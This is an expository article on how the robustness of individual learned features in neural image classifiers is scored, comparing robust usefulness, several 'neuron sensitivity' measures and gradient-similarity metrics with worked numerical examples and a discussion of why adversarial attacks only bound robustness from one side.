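# How reliable are robustness scores for single learned features in neural networks?

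## What does it mean to score the robustness of one feature?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly in a way chosen to cause a mistake. Even simple classifiers can fail this way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the digits wrong. When they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (ink), in whichever direction was more damaging, it got 99% wrong.

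Researchers usually measure how often a whole classifier fails under such changes, but some look inside it instead. A network computes many intermediate numbers on the way to its label, and a small change to the input may alter some of them greatly and others barely. Knowing which ones are fragile would let researchers remove them or train the network not to rely on them. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this motive. When the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is linear in the features, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust ones. The goal is then to identify the features that are both useful and non-robust, which requires scoring each feature separately.

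### Features, representations and allowed changes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a *feature* as a function that takes an input and returns one real number. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both a function that measures how furry the animal in a picture is and the brightness of a single pixel. In practice, people mostly score features that a trained network computes, either the activation (output value) of one unit or a weighted sum of activations, which amounts to a direction in a layer.

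The *representation* of an input is the vector of all activations in one layer, usually the penultimate one. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) use the word this way in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, and note that the rest of the network after that layer is a linear classifier. This classifier, the *readout*, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, the sign of the total decides the label. The penultimate layer is therefore a natural place to look for features, but researchers define those features differently. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, treat the output of each neuron before the readout as a feature. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, works with directions in activation space, and a layer can have more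 of these than it has units.

An *allowed input change* is any change $\delta$ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most a *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. The two most common norms are $\ell_2$, which limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, and $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change in each coordinate to $\epsilon$. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for images is 4/255, or four steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

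A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows all of them to change by 4/255 at once, which gives a change of $\ell_2$ length 0.87. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 rules that out, but it allows a single number to change by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. Changing the norm can therefore reverse the robustness ranking of a feature that reads one pixel and a feature that averages over the whole image, so a robustness score means very little without its norm and budget.

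### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Take a task with two classes and write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues first shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. The *usefulness* of a feature $f$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,],$$

the average of label times feature. It is large when $f$ tends to be positive on one class and negative on the other. If the classes are equally common it is simply the correlation between feature and label, so it cannot exceed 1.

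*Robust usefulness* is the same average after somebody has tampered with every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and the infimum is the lowest value that $y f$ can reach or approach for $\delta$ in $\Delta$. A useful feature is robust if the average of this lowest value is still above zero, and non-robust if it is below zero, because the feature then points, on average, to the wrong class. The feature keeps the scaling it had on clean data, so robust usefulness is not quite a correlation and can drop well below $-1$ when $\Delta$ is large.

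The best-known evidence that useful non-robust features exist comes from the same paper. Ilyas and colleagues took training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. A fresh network trained on these images nevertheless classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every class had one fixed wrong replacement. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The lower figure is stronger evidence, because in that version everything a person can see in the picture points consistently to the wrong answer. However, the experiment tests a network's features collectively and does not score any particular unit.

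A feature can also be fragile without being useful, so it needs both numbers. Lau and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with three small networks that tell drones from birds, aircraft and other things. When one of the three was strongly attacked, a new network trained on the altered images did no better than chance, even on new images altered the same way. The original network had apparently learned features that were easy to disturb and predicted nothing.

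### The linear case, worked out

For a linear feature there is an exact formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived it in a published comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Let the inputs have mean zero, and let

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\sigma_a}, \qquad \sigma_a = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

The vector $a$ holds the weights, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the whole dataset, both classes together. (Using the spread within one class would give different numbers.)

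Because $f$ is linear, $y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) + y f(\delta)$. The first term does not involve $\delta$ and the second does not involve $x$, so the infimum only has to deal with $y f(\delta)$. The budget is symmetric: whenever $\delta$ is allowed, so is $-\delta$. The factor $y$ therefore makes no difference to how low this term can go, and what remains is the lowest value of $a^\top\delta / \sigma_a$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. That value is $-\epsilon \|a\|_* / \sigma_a$, where $\|a\|_*$ is the *dual norm* of $a$, by definition the largest value of $a^\top \delta$ over changes of size one. Hence

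$$\text{robust usefulness} \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \;-\; \epsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a}.$$

The numerator $\epsilon\|a\|_*$ is the *worst-case shift*, the furthest any allowed change can move $a^\top x$. Dividing it by $\sigma_a$ gives the *standardized shift*.

For an $\ell_2$ budget, the dual norm is also the $\ell_2$ norm, and the worst change runs along $a$ or against it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst change moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this change to the 3s and 7s. They also noted that with $n$ coordinates and weights of average size $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. The standard deviation grows too, but only like $\sqrt{n}$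 if the pixels vary independently.

The rest of the discussion uses a small example with two equally common labels, $y = \pm 1$, and an input with two coordinates. Coordinate $x_1$ has mean $0.6y$ and variance 1, and $x_2$ has mean $0.06y$ and variance 0.01. The coordinates are independent given the label. Perturbations have $\ell_2$ norm at most $\epsilon = 0.1$. The features are the coordinates themselves, so $\|a\|_* = 1$ for each.

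| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±0.6 | ±0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worst-case shift | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standardized shift | 0.1 | 1 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.5 | −0.4 |

On clean data the two features predict the label equally well, since $x_2$ behaves like $x_1$ at a tenth of the size. But the class means of $x_2$ are only 0.12 apart, and a change of 0.1 moves the mean of the positive class from 0.06 to $-0.04$, past the midpoint between the classes. If the values in each class follow a normal distribution, guessing the label from the sign of either feature is right 77% of the time. After the worst allowed change, $x_1$ is still right 73% of the time and $x_2$ only 31%. Robust usefulness reaches zero at a budget of 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.06 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ is non-robust at the budget of 0.1 used here but would count as robust at $\epsilon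 = 0.05$.

Elimadi builds a similar contrast into synthetic data with 100 components, 30 of them scaled up by a factor of 6.0 and 70 scaled down to 0.2. A small network compresses them into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. After training on attacked inputs, the network had dropped exactly the 70 small components at every sparsity level in the experiment. But Elimadi defines "non-robust" by size here, so the result shows what such training does with weak signals and not much about other kinds of fragile features.

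The example also shows why the infimum must be inside the average, where each input gets its own worst change. If it were outside, the same change would apply to every input. Researchers call this a universal perturbation, and *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) gives this as the only technical difference from the standard kind. A single fixed $\delta$ adds the same constant to a linear feature on every input. With balanced classes, that raises $y f$ in one class by as much as it lowers it in the other, so the average does not change. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would still score 0.6 under any budget, and no linear feature would count as non-robust. The logistic regression whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% suggests that this is wrong. The attack on it used one pattern with opposite signs for the 3s and the 7s, which a universal perturbation cannot do.

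A second detail that is easy to get wrong in code is the sign of a feature. Ilyas and colleagues remark that if $f$ correlates negatively with the label, then $-f$ is the useful feature. Half the units in a layer may well be of this sort, since the readout can give them negative weights. The code has to fix their signs on clean data before it computes a worst case, because the robust usefulness of $-f$ is not minus that of $f$. The feature $-x_1$ scores $-0.6 - 0.1 = -0.7$ and looks fragile, although it carries the same information as $x_1$. Flipping the sign afterwards does not work, because the attacker would respond to the flip. For example, $x_2$ scores $-0.4$, but $-x_2$ scores $-1.6$, not $0.4$.

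### Nonlinear features have no such formula

Goh's first step fails if the feature is nonlinear. In general, $f(x+\delta)$ does not split into a part for the input and a part for the change, so the worst change differs between inputs and has to be found separately for each one.

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The input space of such a network divides into regions, and within each region a unit deep inside the network computes $a^\top x + b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the region. If all allowed changes to an input stay within one region, the dual norm still gives the exact shift. Often they cross into other regions, and the direction that looks steepest at the starting point can lead away from a larger value a few regions away. Goodfellow and colleagues treated a deep network's loss as linear around each input and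 used the worst change for that linear function. This method is exact for logistic regression, but for a deep network it only gives a guess, which is often very damaging, and a worse change may exist.

Checking every region is possible in principle, but with $d$ input coordinates, $\ell$ layers and $n$ units per layer, the number of regions can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, and $d$ is in the thousands even for tiny images. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over a polyhedron is NP-hard, however loose the approximation factor. No algorithm can therefore be fast on every instance unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. An $\ell_\infty$ budget is a box, which is a polyhedron. Under a standard assumption, going through the regions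 one by one is essentially the best general method. These results concern the hardest possible networks, and a particular trained unit may be much easier, but we can't expect a formula that computes the worst-case shift from the weights.

### What the definitions leave open

Work from 2026 still builds on this seven-year-old framework. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) restates both definitions for tasks with many classes. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applies the relabelling experiment to medical images and reaches 59.24% balanced accuracy on a tissue dataset where guessing gives 11%. Its working definition tests whether a feature still goes with its class after the change that most increases the classifier's loss, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the change that most harms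 the feature itself. A change that increases the classifier's loss may not affect a given unit, so a feature's score can be higher under Mouton, Rabe and colleagues' definition than under Ilyas and colleagues', but never lower.

Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples do not work through predictive patterns in the data. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and tested whether attacks on the original also changed the copies' outputs. A sizable share of the weak attacks hardly changed them. Those attacks seem to exploit quirks of one set of weights. This affects scores for single units because the infimum is taken over every allowed change, including those that work only through such a quirk. A unit can have low robust usefulness because it responds to a fragile pattern in the data or because it has an accidental blind spot,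 and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Anyone computing a score must also decide how to search for the worst change, whether to rescale the feature's movement, and what to rescale it by. The two-feature example makes these decisions look trivial. If a search on $x_2$ stops early, with changes that move it by only half a standard deviation, the score is 0.1 instead of $-0.4$, and the feature appears robust. The budget moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally far in raw terms, so a score based on raw movement, like some neuron sensitivity scores, rates them equally, while their standardized shifts differ by a factor of ten. Movement can also be rescaled by something other than standard deviation. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) divides the shift of a whole layer by the typical distance between the representations of two images.

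The remaining choice is which directions to count as features. A readout uses only a weighted sum, so we could replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with two independent mixtures of them, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions. The robustness scores, however, would change. Goh, for example, obtained a useful, non-robust feature by combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this.

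## Do the published scores measure the same thing?

Few papers on single units report robust usefulness, although *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies it to every unit of the penultimate layer. More often, researchers report a unit's "sensitivity", a word they use for at least two quantities. Some mean how much a change to the input changes the unit's activation, while others mean how much the activation would have to change to alter the network's prediction, so a unit can be sensitive in one sense but not the other.

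### How far an attack moves the unit

In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) used an early score of the first kind. They attacked small image classifiers with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Then they recorded the squared change in each normalized activation.

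The score that later papers took up comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. Their "neuron" is a channel, the map of activations that one filter produces across an image. If channel $m$ has $d_m$ positions and output $F^m(x)$, its sensitivity over $N$ images is

$$S(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d_m}\,\big\|F^m(x_i)-F^m(x_i')\big\|_1,$$

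the mean absolute change per position between a clean image $x_i$ and an adversarial version $x_i'$.

The attack that produced $x_i'$ was optimized to make the classifier wrong, not to move channel $m$. If the readout gives a penultimate unit almost no weight, moving that unit barely affects the classifier's output, so the unit can score near zero even though some other allowed change to the input would move it a long way. A high score therefore shows that a unit can move, but a low score is only weak evidence that it can't. The same holds for the vulnerability score that Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) had proposed shortly before in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, which is nearly identical and also relies on attacks against the classifier.

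Zhang and colleagues computed the score for VGG-16 and Inception-V3 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their main attack was ten-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD, usually with a budget of 8/255. They also tried $\ell_2$ PGD, a one-step gradient attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which searches for a small change that causes a mistake), two attacks that use only the network's outputs, and Gaussian noise.

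They compared sensitivity with a measure of importance to find out whether sensitive units matter for mistakes. When the network assigns an attacked image to class $y$, a penultimate unit's importance is its activation times its readout weight for $y$, which is the amount it adds to that class's score. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.428 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes (1 would mean identical orderings). On ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. This agreement is moderate, and some of it follows from the definitions. Both measures use the activation on the attacked image, and an attack towards class $y$ is most effective when it raises units with large weights for $y$, so those units will tend to rank as both sensitive and important.

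Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive tenth of VGG-16's channels by a factor below one. At a factor of about 0.7, the network's accuracy collapsed even on clean images, while scaling down the same number of other channels did much less damage. At 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, and the one with its sensitive channels scaled down was more robust, but this advantage reversed at lower factors. So the channels that the attack changes most also contribute a lot to classifying clean images.

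They then varied the attack's target class. The list of most sensitive channels stayed much the same in the lower layers but changed a great deal in the upper layers. A channel's score near the readout therefore depends on the target class as well as on the channel itself.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked individual units instead. For each penultimate unit and each image, they searched for the $\ell_2$ change to the image that most shifted the unit's activation, and kept the largest shift from 100 runs. They averaged these shifts over images and divided by the unit's standard deviation on clean images to estimate what they call adversarial sensitivity. In an ordinary ResNet-50, activations shifted by more than ten standard deviations on average. The responses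 of neurons in monkey visual cortex shifted about a tenth as much, although the search there had to rely on an imperfect model of the neurons.

### Later uses of the same name

Several later papers kept the name or formula of Zhang and colleagues' score but changed its purpose. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes neuron sensitivity among 23 metrics for rating whole models. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) also rates networks, by how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes.

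Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, replaced the attack with ordinary edits such as rotation and blur. They summed the movement over many units to pick out images that a network probably gets wrong, so that people would label those first. They selected 5% of the handwritten digits in one test set, and the network had misclassified 81.8% of those images. This is a good use of the formula, but it scores images rather than units. Huang and colleagues also describe neuron sensitivity as the effect of input changes on the model's output, but the formula doesn't include that effect. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) departs furthest from the original meaning, because it measures neuron sensitivity by changes in the network's weights.

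Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, study natural corruptions such as fog. They divide a unit's change by the size of the input change and call the unit $\gamma$-robust if the average ratio is below $\gamma$. A unit that never changes is therefore $\gamma$-robust for every $\gamma$, even though it cannot help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, call a feature robust only if it still predicts the label after the worst change to the input. Yang and colleagues cite the work of Zhang, Madaan and their colleagues as extending that analysis to single neurons. They also note that their own definition leaves out the effect on predictions, which they test separately.

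### How far the unit must move to change the prediction

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) defines the sensitivity of unit $i$ on input $x$, written $\Delta(i,x)$, as the smallest change to the unit's output that flips the network's prediction. A small $\Delta$ means a sensitive unit, so the scale runs the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues'.

For a penultimate unit the formula takes two steps. Let $l_y$ be the score of the predicted class, $l_{\hat y}$ the score of a rival, and $W_{i,y}$ and $W_{i,\hat y}$ the unit's readout weights for them. Adding $\delta$ to the unit changes the gap $l_y - l_{\hat y}$ by $\delta\,(W_{i,y}-W_{i,\hat y})$. The prediction is about to flip when the gap reaches zero, so

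$$\Delta(i,x)=\frac{l_y-l_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}}.$$

With several rivals, the one that gives the value closest to zero counts.

The numerator is the predicted class's lead on this input, and the denominator comes from the readout. The formula leaves out the layers between the input and the unit, so we can't use it to determine whether any allowed input change would move unit $i$ by $\Delta$. With only two classes, the numerator is the same for every unit, so $\Delta$ ranks the units by the difference between each unit's two readout weights. Suri and Evans count it as an advantage that the score does not depend on a particular attack. This is an advantage for studying the readout, but the score also omits how the feature responds to the input.

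To connect $\Delta$ with real inputs, they built an attack that searches for an allowed input on which the network's output resembles what it would be if only unit $i$ had moved by $\Delta$. For each input, they ran the attack separately for each of the 1, 4, 8 or 16 most sensitive units and counted a success if any run changed the prediction. The success rates, in percent, are for $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *Adversarial training* means training on attacked inputs.

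| Network | Full PGD | 1 unit | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.9 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 50.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to lower sensitivity | 49.5 | 27.4 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, an attack guided by one unit succeeds on a third of the images, and using sixteen units works as well as PGD. Because the attack compares outputs, the input change can also move all the other units, so a success doesn't show that moving a single unit fooled the network. Using sixteen units also gives the attack sixteen attempts.

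The third network was trained with Suri and Evans's method, which discourages the readout from relying heavily on any one unit. It kept 92.9% accuracy on clean images, and against PGD it looks about as robust as the adversarially trained network. However, the sixteen-unit attack succeeded on 66.9% of its images and PGD on only 49.5%, so PGD missed many damaging changes.

Attack success is also related to $\Delta$ in only part of the layer. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, success fell as $\Delta$ rose, as expected, but only among the 400 or so units with the lowest $\Delta$, out of 512. Suri and Evans found that the remaining units barely vary across the dataset, so probably no input moves them by $\Delta$. Attacks aimed at these units still found adversarial examples, presumably by moving other units.

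Suri and Evans hoped to make networks more robust by removing sensitive units. Instead, removing the most sensitive 20%, those with the lowest average $\Delta$, lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. They concluded that this contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and useful features.

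### Two units that the scores rank in opposite orders

A small example suggests that there is no contradiction. It has two equally common labels and two input coordinates, $p$ and $q$, which are independent given the label and normally distributed within each class. Their overall standard deviations are 0.25 and 1. The network has two units, $f = 4p$ and $g = q$, which both have a standard deviation of 1, so a difference in scale cannot explain what follows. The usefulness of $f$ is 0.3 and that of $g$ is 0.6. The readout computes $s = f + 3g$ and predicts the label from its sign. The perturbation budget is 0.1 in $\ell_2$ norm.

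In terms of the input, $s = 4p + 3q$, so the input change that harms the classifier most is along the direction $(4, 3)$. A change of length 0.1 in that direction changes $p$ by 0.08 and $q$ by 0.06. This changes $f$ by 0.32 and $g$ by 0.06, which are their scores under Zhang and colleagues' formula. To compute $\Delta$, we use an input with $s = 0.45$. Its prediction flips if $f$ alone falls by 0.45 or $g$ alone falls by 0.15.

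| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Readout weight | 1 | 3 |
| Movement under an attack on the classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Movement needed to flip the prediction (Suri and Evans) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Worst-case shift | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Robust usefulness | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Unit $f$ is more sensitive by the first score, and unit $g$ is more sensitive by the second. Neither unit can flip this prediction alone, since $f$ can move by at most 0.4 and $g$ by at most 0.1. The attack on the classifier still succeeds because it moves both units at once and lowers $s$ by 0.5.

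With both units, the classifier is right on 79% of clean inputs and 73% of attacked inputs. Removing only $g$, which has the smaller $\Delta$, lowers these figures to 62% and 46%, while removing only $f$ gives 77% and 73%. This model contains one robust and one non-robust useful feature, and it shows the same pattern that Suri and Evans found. Their ranking picks out units that the readout relies on, so removing those units is bound to lower accuracy. This may not fully explain their result in a real network, but the result is not evidence against non-robust features.

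Madaan and colleagues did gain robustness by pruning. They learned which units to drop by minimizing the loss on adversarial inputs. At the same time, they trained the remaining network against attacks, with a penalty on how much the attacks changed its units' activations. They did not use $\Delta$, so the two pruning results are compatible.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) combines the two kinds of sensitivity. It runs the network on the clean image, replaces one unit's value with its value from the attacked image, and measures how much the class probabilities change. In the example, this swap lowers $s$ by 0.32 for $f$ and by 0.18 for $g$. The swap measures how much damage a given attack does through each unit, which neither movement nor readout weight measures alone.

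Recent papers still use the unit-to-output meaning. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) defines sensitivity as the change in a model's predictions when its feature representation varies. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, add noise to the units and call a unit robust if a lot of noise barely changes the prediction. An adversarially trained VGG-16 classified 79.73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly with all its units, and 99.87% with only the "robust" ones. This improvement looks too good, probably because Kim and colleagues fit the noise levels to each image using its true label, so the choice of units can reveal the label.

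### Robustness without usefulness

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) argues that robust usefulness mixes two properties. It can be low because the features are fragile or because they never predicted much. For linear features, Goh's formula separates the two, since robust usefulness is usefulness minus the standardized shift. A feature with a usefulness of 0.05 and a standardized shift of 0.1 scores −0.05 and counts as non-robust. The feature $x_1$ from the earlier example has the same standardized shift but scores 0.5 because it is more useful.

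Benz and colleagues make the separation for whole networks. They measure usefulness by accuracy on clean images and robust usefulness by accuracy under attack. For robustness itself they use *local input gradient similarity* (LIGS),

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla \ell(x,y)\cdot\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla \ell(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)\|}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, the gradient is with respect to the input, and $\nu$ is a small perturbation, usually Gaussian noise. LIGS is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction around every input, as it does when the loss is locally linear. The motive is earlier work that connects local linearity with robustness.

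They applied this to batch normalization, a common layer type that standardizes activations during training. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.25 from 29.2% to 9.2%. In a ResNet-18, LIGS was clearly lower with batch normalization throughout standard training, and training a network to increase LIGS made it much more robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) similarly reports that two robustly trained ImageNet models were about a hundred times closer to locally linear than an ordinary one. So local linearity is a reasonable indicator of robustness among deep networks of similar design.

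LIGS does not measure robustness in general. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 3s and 7s whose LIGS is exactly 1, the best possible value, but whose error rate under attack was 99%. Its LIGS is 1 because the gradient of its loss always points along the weight vector, with a sign that depends only on the label. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so a steep function can score the same as a flat one. Using the gradient of a single unit instead of the loss would not help, because every linear feature would score 1, including both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

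### Which score for which question

| Score | Change applied | Quantity measured | Role of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust usefulness (Ilyas and colleagues) | Worst input change for the feature | Average of label times feature | Part of the score |
| Neuron sensitivity (Zhang and colleagues) | Input change that fools the classifier | Mean absolute movement of the unit | Only through the attack |
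| Adversarial sensitivity (Guo, Lee and colleagues) | Input change that moves the unit most | Movement in standard deviations | None |
| $\gamma$-robustness (Yang and colleagues) | Natural corruption of the input | Movement relative to the input change | None |
| Neuron sensitivity (Suri and Evans) | Direct change to the unit | Smallest change that flips the prediction | None; uses the predicted class |
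| LIGS (Benz and colleagues) | Random noise on the input | Change in the direction of the loss gradient | Through the loss |

Zhang and colleagues' score, ideally together with the swap of single values, is suited to finding out what a particular attack does inside a network. Suri and Evans's $\Delta$ is suited to checking whether a readout depends too heavily on a few units, and LIGS to comparing networks or following one network through training. Yang and colleagues' ratio is suited to studying the effects of fog and blur, which are not chosen to do harm.

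The standardized shift, which Guo, Lee and colleagues estimate, and robust usefulness can both measure the robustness of a feature in its own right. The standardized shift doesn't depend on a label, so it is the better choice if the feature may later be used for another task. Robust usefulness is better for deciding whether to keep the feature for the present task. Both scores require finding the worst input change for that particular feature, and a search may not find it.

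## Why does an attack give only an upper bound on a feature's robustness?

An attack tries some of the allowed changes to an input $x$ with label $y$ and returns one of them, $\delta_A$. If $\delta_A$ lies in the allowed set $\Delta$, then by the definition of an infimum

$$\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta) \;\le\; y f(x+\delta_A).$$

This inequality holds for every input, so it also holds on average. The left side averages to the true robust usefulness and the right side to the value measured with the attack, so the measured value is either exact or too high. Similarly, $|f(x+\delta_A)-f(x)|$ cannot exceed the worst-case shift, so the measured shift is either exact or too small. Both errors make the feature look more robust than it is.

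The proof assumes that the attack respects the budget and that $f$ always returns the same value for the same input. If a network adds random noise to its input, an attack that keeps the lowest of many evaluations may keep a value that is low because of the noise, and the inequality can fail.

An attack can therefore show that a feature is fragile on the tested inputs, but not that it is robust. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a paper on proving properties of networks, also states that an unsuccessful attack doesn't guarantee that a region is safe. For whole classifiers, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high measured accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation can't distinguish the two.

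Guo, Lee and colleagues found earlier that attacks could move units in an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than ten standard deviations. A better attack could only increase that figure, so it is safe as a minimum for how far the units can move. Their comparison with monkey neurons is less secure, because the figures for the units and the neurons may both be too low, by different amounts, so the ratio between them could be wrong in either direction.

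### How searches fall short

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the error into three parts. The first comes from using a norm budget in place of the set of all changes that a person would hardly notice. The second comes from replacing the quantity of interest with a substitute that is easier to optimize. The third comes from searching for the maximum of that substitute with a method that may miss it. A feature's score is defined for a particular budget, so only the last two parts matter here.

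A classifier is either right or wrong on an input, which gives an attack no useful gradient. Attacks therefore usually maximize the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network assigns the true class a low probability. Xia and colleagues describe a small three-class network in which maximizing the loss can miss a mistake. With their weights, if each coordinate of the input $(-0.6, 0.5)$ can change by up to 0.2, the loss is highest at $(-0.4, 0.3)$, where the prediction is still right, even though the network makes a mistake at $(-0.4, 0.7)$, where the loss is lower.

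A feature is already a real number, so an attack can optimize it directly. Some scores, such as the one from Zhang and colleagues, instead use an attack on the classifier. In the earlier two-unit example, attacking the classifier understated the worst-case shift by a fifth for $f$ and two fifths for $g$.

Standard software can make this worse. *MixedNUTS* (2024) points out that AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, does not record the altered image if the classifier's prediction stays the same. Anyone who used its output to score a unit would get a shift of zero for each of those images, even if the attack had shifted the unit a lot.

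An attack with the right objective can still overestimate robustness if it stops too early. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with unusually strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). After five PGD steps, that network's accuracy was 7.11%, against 0.12% for the other. After 100 steps, its accuracy was also below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack early.

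More steps do not help if the attack has settled on a poor local optimum. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) ran PGD until it converged, and another method still did significantly better on adversarially trained models. The usual remedy is to restart from other random points. Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks, with restarts, and keep the best result for each image, so extra computation can only tighten the estimate. They rate each attack by how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks they ran, so an attack rated 100% may still have missed the true worst case.

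An attack may also find a damaging change but fail to return it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point on its path instead of the best one. When they repeated the original evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms its input images, the attack found an adversarial example on its path but returned a harmless image for 33% of the images. Anyone scoring a feature can avoid this by recording the feature's value at every step and keeping the most extreme one.

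*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a comparison of 102 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, one attack scored 90.9% of the best known performance in one library's version and 26% in another's. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

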